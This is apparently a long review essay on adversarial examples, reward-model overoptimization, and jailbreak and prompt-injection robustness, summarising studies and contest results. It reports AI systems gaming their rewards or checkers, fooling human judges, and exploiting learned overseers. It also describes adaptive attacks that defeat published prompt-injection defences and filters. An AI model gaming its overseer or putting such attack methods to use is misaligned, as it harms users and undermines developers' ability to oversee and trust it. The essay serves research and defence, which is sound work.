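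The linear explanation assumes that an image and its altered version lie within one linear piece of the network. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that the two usually lie in different pieces, and that the path between them crosses more pieces than a path in a random direction. The paper concluded that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption. But a function made of many linear pieces can still rise steadily across them, so the result doesn't rule out the looser idea that thousands of small effects add up.

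### Patterns that are real but fragile

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed a different cause. A classifier's training rewards accuracy and nothing else, so the classifier will use any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that people can't see. Some of these are fragile, in the sense that a tiny change to the image reverses them. Formally, with labels y of +1 or −1, a pattern f is useful if it correlates with the label:

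$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] > 0$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst small change δ that an attacker can make:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\ y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] > 0$$

On this account, adversarial examples come from patterns that satisfy the first condition but not the second.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (2019) reports an experiment in which researchers altered ordinary photographs very slightly so that a standard classifier would give each one a randomly chosen wrong label, then relabelled the photographs to match. A picture labelled "cat" might still look exactly like a dog. The researchers trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. It got 63.3% right on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, where guessing would get 10% and normal training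 gets 95.3%. The new classifier should have learned nothing useful if the alterations were meaningless quirks of the first one, so they must have carried real information about what the classes look like.

Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set that kept mainly the patterns an adversarially trained model used. A classifier trained on this set in the ordinary way was considerably resistant to attack.

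The two explanations imply different ways to remove the flaw. If near-linearity is to blame, a different type of network might not have it. Goodfellow and colleagues found that one highly nonlinear design was still fooled, but its average confidence when wrong was only 1.2%. They couldn't train deeper versions to perform well, though they hoped better training methods would eventually make such networks practical. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, changing the network isn't enough, because any model trained only for accuracy will learn the fragile patterns. Developers would have to specify which changes to an input should not matter, and might lose accuracy by doing so. The loss isn't inevitable, because Ilyas and colleagues also describe an artificial task in which a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, although ordinary training doesn't find such a classifier.

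Their explanation fits reward models fairly well. If raters tend to prefer good answers, and good answers tend to be neatly formatted, then formatting predicts ratings, and a reward model that relies on it is correct by the standard of its training. Formatting stops predicting quality once another system starts producing it to raise its score.

Other researchers dispute parts of this account. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the fragile patterns are useful in general, because if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) identifies adversarial examples that don't use these patterns and look like flaws specific to one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had accepted that such examples might exist. If both kinds of adversarial example are common, removing the fragile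 patterns would fix only some of the flaws.

### Robustness after a decade of work

Classifiers can resist these attacks much better than they could in 2013, but the best still fail often. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained classifiers from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every entry with the same four attacks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classified 93.6% of ordinary test images correctly, but only 75.28% when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the 30 robust models averaged 73.12% on ordinary images and 46.69% under attacks half as strong.

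Robust models are also less accurate. The best ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10 gets 99.5%, about six points more than the most robust model. Some of this gap comes from differences in design, but when Bunzel compared robust and ordinary models of the same design, the robust ones still scored between 4 and 14 points lower on average, depending on the test. One would expect this if robust models have to give up patterns that really do predict the label, but also if robust training is simply harder, so the gap can't settle the argument about causes.

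*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), a study of robust ImageNet classifiers that includes 17 from the same leaderboard, concludes that a classifier that resists small changes to an image does not necessarily categorize images as people do.

Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher who has spent years breaking published defences, described the experience to alignment researchers in a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. By his count, the field wrote more than 9,000 papers in ten years and made very limited progress on telling a cat from guacamole, which a five-year-old can do. When researchers introduced a standard attack in 2020, past results suggested steady improvement, and he could imagine the trend reaching about 90% on CIFAR-10 within a few years. Four years later the best results had levelled off.

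One of his examples, a defence presented at a leading security conference, classified ordinary images with 92% accuracy. When he ran its designers' attack code, the classifier became more accurate, although an attack should make it less accurate. He changed one character to reverse the direction of the attack, and accuracy fell to 5%.

Checking a neural network's defences ought to be easy. Training a network means adjusting its weights, step by step, to reduce its error. Attacking it uses the same method, but keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to increase the error. Anyone who can train a network can therefore search it for flaws. Ordinary software has no such gradient to follow, so people have to look for its bugs one by one. This is a good reason to worry more about learned objectives than about a list of written rules with the same number of flaws.

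The attackers in this research have advantages that a model in training usually lacks. They are assumed to know every weight and to be able to change any pixel, while a language model learning from a reward model receives only scores and has to work with words, which can't be adjusted by tiny amounts. Carlini thought the field might have chosen too hard a problem by assuming such a strong attacker. He thought text might turn out to be easier to defend than images, but that nobody would know how to tell whether a defence had worked.

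Carlini defends testing against an adversary as a way to estimate the worst case. If someone trying to make a model misbehave can't do it, the model won't misbehave by chance either. But an attacker's success doesn't show that a training process would find the same flaw. Carlini advised alignment researchers to choose a problem that doesn't require solving adversarial examples first.

### A model trained against a learned overseer

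FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, argues that most plans for aligning advanced AI require running a search against a learned objective. Its *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) divides such plans into a main system, which acts in the world, and helpers, such as reward models, which train or check it. The paper argues that all current machine learning systems, including helpers, have exploitable errors. Training the main system to raise a helper's score would therefore reward it for exploiting the helper's errors, and developers would end up with a system that satisfies the helper but isn't aligned.

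A simple search can be enough to find flaws in a learned objective. According to FAR.AI, many algorithms for generating adversarial examples are far simpler than the networks they defeat, and its researchers learned how to beat a superhuman Go program using a small fraction of the effort that went into training it. FAR.AI also notes that reward models for language can give high scores to gibberish. In one robotics experiment, a trained system fooled its human judges by appearing to grasp an object without doing so.

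In another example, from research on defences, some classifiers trained against small perturbations learned to defeat the usual attack method, which follows gradients, by making the gradients uninformative. They looked robust to that method but were still highly vulnerable to adversarial examples made using another network.

Developers can keep correcting an overseer, which is a great advantage over a published classifier. If the main system produces answers that the reward model overrates, people can see those answers, label them as bad, and retrain the reward model. One participant in an online discussion of the problem argued that poor robustness therefore only means that the overseer needs more labelled examples, and that larger models tend to learn from fewer. This argument holds as long as people recognize the bad answers. FAR.AI's researchers accept that correction is relatively easy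 in that case, but they worry that the main system may find exploits faster than people can correct them, or learn to fool people too. They suggest periodically returning the main system to an earlier state and retraining it with the corrected overseer, so that an exploit has to work against the overseer again. Differences between the two versions may then reveal the exploit.

They gave a 20% chance that someone would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, 45% that it would happen afterwards, and 35% that it would never happen. These are guesses, and "solved" here means that attackers can't practically cause a catastrophe, so many harmless flaws could remain. In their example, a reward model for a self-driving car gives 1 point for arriving, 3 for circling the block whenever certain stickers appear on the road signs, and −10 for crashing. An attacker could use the stickers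 to keep the car circling, which would delay the passenger but not cause a crash.

How much of this applies to a system depends on how its developers train it. FAR.AI subjectively rated the risk that a main system will exploit its helper. The table adds two common training methods that FAR.AI did not rate.

| Method | What decides which outputs succeed | Does it search against a learned objective? | FAR.AI's rating |
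|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, including pretraining on text | Resemblance to recorded examples | No | Low to medium |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | The reward model's score | Yes | High |
| Scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge other AI systems | The assisted overseer's verdict | Yes | High |
| Iterated distillation and amplification, in which a model learns to imitate a group of its own copies working together | Resemblance to the group's answers | Not directly | Medium |
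| Testing or inspecting a finished model | Nothing, unless developers retrain until it passes | Only through repeated retraining | Low to medium |
| Drawing many answers and keeping the best | The reward model's score | Yes, more so with more answers | Not rated |
| Reinforcement learning with tests or an answer checker | A program that people wrote | No, though the program may have flaws | Not rated |

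Imitation is the clearest exception. A model that learns by imitation gains nothing from finding an odd output that a judge would overrate, because the recorded examples don't contain it. The closest it comes to reward hacking is memorizing its examples, which is fairly benign. But imitation alone seldom makes a system much better than the people it imitates, so developers add methods that do search. Imitation can also pass on cheats that an earlier search found, as it did in the Countdown-Code models.

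### Whether an agent has to search for its grader's errors

Alex Turner thinks this problem comes from two popular designs, not from alignment itself. In one, a system tries to get a high score from a grader. In the other, it searches all possible plans for the one that maximizes a fixed formula. Both designs encourage the system to find plans that the grader or formula overrates, and Turner doesn't expect anyone to build a grader that never overrates a plan. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural".

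He gives the example of an AI meant to produce diamonds. If it cares only about how many diamonds a very smart person thinks its plan will produce, it has a reason to deceive that person. An AI that cares about diamonds themselves would choose plans that it expects to produce diamonds. It would have no reason to look for plans that fool its own judgement, since those plans wouldn't produce any. Similarly, someone who wants to enjoy a holiday won't choose a plan that merely tricks them into expecting to enjoy it.

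Such an AI's values would not need to be right in every situation either. Turner imagines a kind man who becomes abusive whenever he enters one particular holiday home. If he knows this about himself, he can stay away from the house and try to change. A grader has no such protection from an unlimited search, which will seek out the situations in which the grader fails.

Some critics said that an AI that always picks the highest-scoring plan would outcompete one that doesn't. Turner answered that the opposite is true, because such an AI has to spend effort protecting its scoring formula from its own search. Others thought his argument worked only against simple graders that never change. They argued that a grader made of a billion learned patterns could lose a few of them and work much as before, just as his imperfect agent could.

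A more serious reply was that any useful AI must choose its actions very selectively, so its developers need some reason to think that it selects for good outcomes. That reason usually involves information from people, which can be wrong whether it goes into a grader or into the AI's values. Giving an AI exactly the right goal may be as unrealistic as building a perfect overseer. Turner replied that values needn't be perfect, since decent people don't have perfect values. One critic answered that sufficiently bad errors are disastrous in both designs, because they lead the AI either to manipulate its grader or to compete with people for resources in pursuit of the wrong thing.

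Turner has a good argument against assuming that a capable agent must look for errors in whatever judges it. That argument concerns the trained model's behavior, while FAR.AI's is mainly about the training process. Even if an AI has no interest in fooling its reward model, training will reinforce any answers it happens to write that the reward model overrates. In experiments that increase the optimization pressure on reward models, true quality does eventually fall.

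Turner's view does change how much of the grader's error matters. If a model's own tendencies keep it among sensible answers, training can reinforce only the errors that the grader makes on those answers, not every error an unlimited search could find. Six of the eight Countdown-Code models trained by reinforcement learning alone never learned to use an open loophole, which is consistent with this, though their checker was a simple program and their training was short. Developers can also deliberately keep a model close to its starting point, by strongly penalizing drift or by drawing only a few answers and keeping the best.

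## How true performance falls as a proxy is optimized harder

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI optimized against the same flawed objective at several strengths and measured the true objective each time. Paying people to rate the outputs of every experiment would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score, which they called the gold score, as the true objective. The proxies were smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, trained on 90,000 comparisons to predict which of two answers the gold model preferred.

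The researchers then pushed a language model toward answers that a proxy scored highly, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers to a question and the one with the highest proxy score is chosen. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

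### The curve

To put both methods on one scale, Gao and colleagues measured how far the optimized model had moved from the starting model. They used the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of how many times more probable the new model's answers have become. Their unit of distance, d, is its square root:

$$d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{init}}\right)}$$

For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence depends only on the number of answers drawn:

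$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

They then looked for formulas that fitted the gold score R, counted from the starting model's average. For best-of-n sampling and for reinforcement learning they settled on

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α describes how much the search gains at first, and β describes how quickly that gain shrinks. Both depend on the proxy and the optimization method.

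Suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.25 under best-of-n sampling. These values are illustrative, not ones that Gao and colleagues fitted.

| Answers drawn per question | d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

The true score peaks at d = 2, after about 150 draws. At d = 4 the winning answers are on average no better than the model's first answer, and beyond that they are worse. Reaching d = 4 takes more than 160,000 times as many draws as reaching the peak, because d² grows only with the logarithm of the number of draws, n. Between about 30 and 1,000 draws, the true score stays within 5% of its maximum, so a developer who misjudges the best number of draws by a factor of five loses very little.

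With the same constants, the formula for reinforcement learning peaks at d ≈ 20. This doesn't make reinforcement learning safer, because it needs far more KL divergence for the same improvement. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

The researchers fitted the formulas to data rather than deriving them from a theory. But they chose the one for best-of-n sampling after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

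### Why the score falls instead of levelling off

In the planner and grader model with bell-curve errors, half of the winning plan's grade was error, but its true value kept rising as the search widened. Gao and colleagues prove more generally that if a proxy equals the truth plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting on it always helps, though less than the proxy predicts. Their gold scores did fall, so this kind of noise alone cannot explain their results.

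They attribute this to a hard search reaching outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were better throughout the training examples, a reward model may learn to always score longer answers higher, and a strong search will then find answers that are far too long. They had seen this in other experiments with the same kind of model.

One of the questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest. Out of 100, its top-scoring answer was about a tornado full of sharp debris, which the gold model scored far lower than the sponge. Out of 30,000, it was a definition of a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge. The gold score rises and falls smoothly only when averaged over many questions.

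Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked when a penalty on drift, like the KL term in the usual training objective, guarantees a good result. They treat the proxy score as true quality plus an error, and find that the answer depends heavily on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare. The chance of an extreme value shrinks at least exponentially in a light-tailed distribution, such as a bell curve, and more slowly in a heavy-tailed one, such as financial returns, where one huge loss can outweigh years of ordinary trading.

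Suppose the chance that a reward model overrates an answer by more than t is 1/t³. A model could then behave exactly as before, except that one answer in a thousand is overrated by more than 1,000. This raises its average score by about 1.5, but its KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.013. If instead one answer in a million is overrated by more than a million, the average rises by the same amount and the divergence falls to about 0.00003. If the errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the same rise would require a divergence of at least 1.1, however the model achieved it. So when errors are heavy-tailed, a penalty on divergence can't stop a model from reaching an enormous proxy score with no gain in true quality. Kwa and colleagues call this lack of real improvement "catastrophic", but their theorem doesn't establish whether the rare overrated answers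 do any harm.

The researchers prove that such models exist, but training would not necessarily find one. With an ordinary penalty, they think the model is more likely to drift a long way and perhaps improve. They are more worried about a common variant in which developers adjust the penalty to keep the drift near a fixed target.

When errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, loosening the penalty makes true quality rise without limit. Kwa and colleagues therefore tested whether two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, had light-tailed scores. The scores on thousands of sampled texts were mostly close to a bell curve, though one test on random text was ambiguous. The researchers also searched for text with extreme scores, using the kind of search that finds jailbreaks. Producing the best text it found 1% of the time would have raised the average score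 by about 0.02 while adding about 13 units of KL divergence. The tests could cover only a tiny part of the possible texts, so heavy tails may still exist.

If the tails are light, Kwa and colleagues suspect that Gao's gold scores fell because the errors aren't independent of quality. Their example is a proxy that scores very good and very bad answers perfectly but makes large, light-tailed errors on mediocre ones, averaging zero. The highest scores then go to overrated mediocre answers. In the limit, true quality approaches the upper edge of the mediocre range, not the average as they say, but it still stops improving. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, conclude that when quality and error both have light tails, dependence between them doesn't change the nature of the effect. That is hard to reconcile with this example unless they mean a narrower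 kind of dependence. So the theory doesn't yet explain Gao's curve, the best-measured in the field.

### Larger reward models, more data and larger policies

Larger proxies did better in Gao's experiments, and the improvement was regular enough to predict the peak gold score from a proxy's size. In the worked case, a reward model that halved β would double the height of the peak and move it to d = 4, where the gains from the original proxy had fallen to zero.

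More data also helped, but below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons clearly improved the proxies, while training on the same comparisons four times made no difference.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale to find out exactly how much data helps. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies, with 0.6 to 4 billion, learned from up to 300,000 comparisons. They drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 test questions and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached. Both their theory and their data suggest that the gain at the peak grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M:

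$$\text{peak gain} \propto \sqrt{\log M}$$

Taken literally, this means going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the peak by only about 41%. A plain logarithm fitted their smallest proxies almost equally well, but growth in proportion to the number of comparisons, or to its square root, fitted much worse. The pattern held when they added enough noise to the comparisons to reverse a third of the labels.

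The effect of the size of the model being optimized, called the policy, is less clear. Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes. The larger policy started out better and gained less, but it peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories, with language models as judges. With judges that reasoned before giving a verdict, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of a run of about 460 steps, the 4-billion one at around step 320 and the largest at around step 130. Larger policies may have exploited these judges sooner, but the researchers measured training steps, not KL divergence, so the two results may not conflict. With judges that answered immediately, larger policies did better.

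In their main result, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed test, but in seven of eight matched settings they produced worse writers, according to the same gold model. One judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better writer than a later version with 82.3% accuracy. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that two reward models with equal test error would hold up equally well under optimization. The new result suggests that test accuracy isn't enough for choosing a reward model, although the researchers also trained the two kinds of judge differently.

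True performance also falls without a separate reward model. In direct preference optimization, developers train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fits this method when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold score. Correcting for answer length, a suspected cause, didn't stop the decline and may have made it worse.

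### Sudden drops

In other experiments, true performance fell abruptly. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine flawed rewards in four simulated settings: road traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing and a video game. They trained agents of very different sizes on each. Larger agents earned a lower true reward in five of the nine cases, and in four of those the drop was sharp.

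In one traffic simulation, the agent controls cars that have to merge onto a busy motorway. The designers want short journeys, but the reward is the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to let the merging cars in, which slowed the others a little. Above a certain size, the networks stopped the merging cars. Average speed went up because most of the cars were already on the motorway, but the passengers in the stopped cars made no progress.

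A positive correlation between the proxy and the true reward gave little protection against exploitation. In most of Pan's cases, the two were strongly and positively correlated even in agents that exploited the proxy's flaw. The correlation was negative only in the traffic case.

Two of the five failures are more debatable than the traffic one. The larger insulin agents lowered the patient's medical risk, and they count as failures because the researchers had chosen cost as the true objective. The pandemic agent kept both hospital use and restrictions low by acting early, but the true reward included a political penalty for restrictions that looked unnecessary. In the other four cases, the true reward did not drop as the agents got larger. But in one of them, a video game whose flawed reward put too little weight on smooth flying, the flawed and true rewards rose together early in training,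 and then the true reward fell as training continued.

Gao's curves are smooth, while Pan's have jumps. One likely reason is that Gao's gold score averages over many questions, each with its own small exploits, while each of Pan's agents has a single task with one large exploit. The jump comes when a network becomes able to carry out that exploit. Because each of Pan's agents came from a separate training run, a jump across network sizes doesn't show that performance would change sharply during a single run.

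Runs with automatic checkers don't follow one pattern either. When models began to cheat on the Countdown-Code puzzles, Khalifa and colleagues saw true performance level off in two models and drop in two others. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes models that switched from hacking to honest solving and then back to hacking. They went back sooner when honest solutions earned less reward. With easier problems, one of the two models tested never went back.

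*SimHack* (2026) tries to predict such a change before training starts, using a few earlier runs to forecast the first step at which at least half of a model's attempts are hacks. In its programming experiments, models that hacked more often at the start didn't necessarily reach that point earlier, so the initial rate alone isn't enough to predict when it will happen.

### Delaying the decline

The simplest remedy is to stop optimizing early. In Gao et al.'s reinforcement learning runs, a penalty on KL divergence had the same effect as early stopping. It halted the policy's drift sooner, but at any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. Gao et al. caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

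Another remedy is making the proxy less confident about answers it knows little about. In the idealized problem that Aouad and colleagues analyse, true performance never falls, and levels off only when the information in the comparisons runs out. Their ideal proxy gives unfamiliar answers the average score, so a longer search doesn't find unfamiliar answers with high scores. Real reward models extrapolate instead. Developers can approximate the ideal by training several reward models and lowering an answer's score when they disagree, a method that *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) identifies as practical. It works only if the models make different mistakes. Goodfellow's twelve digit classifiers were nearly as easy to fool together as separately, and one of the studies that Aouad and colleagues cite found, in the words of its title, that ensembles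 of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

Gao and colleagues also estimate how much developers gain by retraining the proxy on the policy's latest answers. If the policy travels a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new proxy for each, the final gold score rises by

$$\beta\, d \log k$$

Each doubling of the number of stages therefore adds the same amount, but going from one stage to two takes one extra round of data collection, while going from 16 to 32 takes 16. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, which nobody had checked when the estimate was made. It is consistent with the survey by Wang and colleagues, which reports that the gains from retraining shrink over successive rounds.

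Newer methods act on the training run itself. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, found that when models learned to hack, their weights moved in noticeably different directions than in clean runs. Confining the updates to directions from a clean run preserved more of the real performance on mathematics problems. However, this method only delayed the hacking, and it requires a clean run.

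All of these support the engineering reading. A developer can measure the decline, and more careful work delays its onset. No remedy here eliminates the decline outside an idealized model, but that isn't necessary if the developer stops optimizing near the peak.

### Finding the place to stop

Stopping near the peak of true performance requires knowing where the peak is. Gao and colleagues could find it because they could check a gold model at every point. The proxy's score doesn't show where the peak is because it keeps rising, and they couldn't find a satisfactory formula for that score.

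In ordinary training, developers have to keep measuring the performance they want separately from the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run that trained a model to search for information and answer questions. The reward added up separate points for searching a lot, citing sources, using the right format and answering correctly. It held at about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The developers noticed because they were also checking answers on held-out questions. This check is easy when questions have known answers, but tasks without an answer key need human judgement, which is expensive and sometimes wrong.

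Detectors that work without the true objective have a mixed record. Pan and colleagues tested detectors that flag agents whose behavior differs suspiciously from that of a small trusted agent. Each detector did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) grouped a model's answers by how training on each one would change the model's weights. A strong language model, standing in for a human expert, then inspected 16 examples from each group. On logic problems and programming, this method scored around 80% on a measure that penalizes both missed hacks and false alarms, against about 60% for the better of two rival methods. It worked best early in training and got worse once more than 90% of the answers were hacks.

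The gold score may be a poor guide to true performance. Raychev and colleagues built theirs by training a model on Reddit votes, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs of stories that people had written. It may be less reliable on stories from a heavily optimized policy. In one of their highest-scoring settings, 94% of the stories opened with the same line. When a different model judged a sample of the best stories from the two kinds of judge, it picked those from the supposedly better kind in 42 of 80 cases, close to chance. Gao and colleagues admit the same limitation, since their gold model can't capture any gap between what raters choose and what people want.

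Even a perfect gold score, averaged over many questions, reveals very little about rare outputs. Suppose an optimized model gives a terrible answer to one question in 100,000, and that this answer scores 10 standard deviations below normal. The average falls by 0.0001 standard deviations, which would not show on any of these curves. The model could be exactly at the peak, apparently stopped in time, and still give that answer. An average is a reasonable test for a writing assistant, where an occasional bad answer does little harm, but testing a safeguard that has to hold every time requires searching for its worst output.

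## What jailbreaks show about safeguards on language models

People have searched for language models' worst outputs on a very large scale. Developers train a model to refuse certain requests and often add filters that check its inputs and outputs. Outsiders then try one input after another until something gets through. In a jailbreak, the attacker is usually the user. In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who hides instructions in something the model reads for the user, such as an email or a web page, hoping the model will follow them. Researchers who study these attacks usually count failed attempts too, which the lists of exploits don't.

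### Twelve defences, retested

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The team came mostly from AI companies, and Carlini had spent years breaking defences for image classifiers. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. But researchers usually test a defence against a fixed list of old attacks, or against an automated attack that hasn't been adapted to it. Nasr and colleagues let the attacker adapt to each defence and use plenty of computing power.

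Researchers tested four kinds of defence for language models: instructions that keep the model's attention on the user's request, further training on examples of attacks, a separate filter in front of the model, and a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. For each defence, they picked the attack they thought most likely to work. One was an evolutionary search in which a language model proposed changes to the attacks. Another used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attacks, after giving it the methods section of the paper that described the defence. The researchers also held a contest to find attacks, with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

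Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The failure rate of Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, rose from a reported 2% to 96%. Circuit Breakers, a method of training models to resist jailbreaks, failed 100% of the time on a standard set of harmful requests. Data Sentinel, a hidden check, failed in every case, although its designers had reported that it missed almost nothing.

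The evolutionary search gives the cleanest comparison because the researchers ran it on the same models with and without each defence. They used a benchmark of office tasks for AI agents and allowed up to 800 attempts per task.

| Defence | Fixed attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adapted search on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adapted search on GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks Gemini 2.5 Pro completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
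| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks text) | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the request) | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

PIGuard and MELON stopped every fixed attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the adapted search still got past them most of the time. PIGuard, the most resistant filter, also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent finished by almost half. The search rarely used all its allowed attempts. Successful attacks typically took 13 attempts against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro and 46 with PIGuard in place.

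GPT-5 Mini did better. The fixed attack never worked on it, and the adapted search failed about half the time when the model was used with Spotlighting or PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would break these combinations too, but they didn't test this. Some of the differences in that column are probably noise, since it's hard to see why adding the Protect AI filter would make the model easier to attack.

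Human attackers as a group did better still. They beat all 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both they and the automated search attempted, while the search beat 69%. But this compares many people with a single run of a program. Of the three people who attempted all 29, one did better than the search and two did worse. Most submissions in the contest failed. For some defended models, the published success rate per submission rounds to 0.0%, so fewer than one submission in 2,000 worked.

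Two things limit what these results show about defences in general. The researchers wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was, so they assumed an attacker with a lot of information. Their search could use a filter's confidence score, for example, which an ordinary customer might not see. They also left out a class of defences against which their attack was bound to fail in most of the test tasks. Agents with these defences fix their plan before reading any outside text, so the text cannot change it. Nasr and colleagues object that such agents can do only a limited range of tasks. But Yudkowsky recommends this kind of design because it removes an assumption instead of trying to protect one, as the other defences do, and the study provides no evidence against it.

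### Three ways to count successes

Published success rates for attacks on language models range from under 1% to 100%, partly because studies measure different things. Some measure how often a single attempt works, some how often an attacker succeeds within a fixed number of attempts, and some whether anyone succeeds at all.

Gray Swan, the security company behind the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, has run the largest public contests in attacking language models. In a 2025 contest, participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times, or about 3.4% of the time (Gray Swan, 2025). A second contest focused on prompt injections that the user would not notice. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, with rates for individual models ranging from 0.5%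 to 8.5%. These are rates per attempt, and every model failed at least once.

The company's tracker allows 15 attempts, and its results vary much more between models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights are public. Fakti reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Models with public weights generally did worse than closed ones. A developer's choices therefore seem to matter a great deal, although the figures don't show which ones.

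More attempts help an attacker, but by less than they would if each attempt had the same independent chance of success. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports how often strong prompt injections from Gray Swan's benchmark got past Claude Opus 4.5. The last column shows what the success rate would be if every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance.

| Attempts | Observed success | Success if attempts were independent |
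|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The gap at 100 attempts probably means that some targets are much harder than others, and that the search uses up the easy ones first. A later model shows the same pattern. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been about 38%. So a stronger search found more flaws in both models, as the adversarial premise predicts, but with diminishing returns.

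Jailbreaks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 only 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 33.6% within ten attempts for Opus 4.5. The two tests may not have used the same attacks, though, and Anthropic has an interest in how its own model compares.

Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes a test of 15 closed models by Cisco, which sells security products. Cisco compared single requests with longer conversations in which the attacker reacts to refusals. Against Google's Gemini 3 Pro, about 18% of single requests and 73% of conversations succeeded. The success rate against the Claude models rose from the low single digits to between 11% and 16%. Against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast it reached 88%, though switching on the model's reasoning mode cut that roughly in half.

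By contrast, attacks on Amazon's three Nova models succeeded less often in conversations than in single messages, and one of these models had the lowest conversation rate of all, about 8%. The two tests must have used attacks of different quality, because an attacker who is allowed to continue a conversation can always stop after the first message.

### What a jailbreak costs

Security engineers judge a safeguard by how hard it is to break, since they seldom expect one to be unbreakable. Safeguards on language models have quickly become harder to break in some areas.

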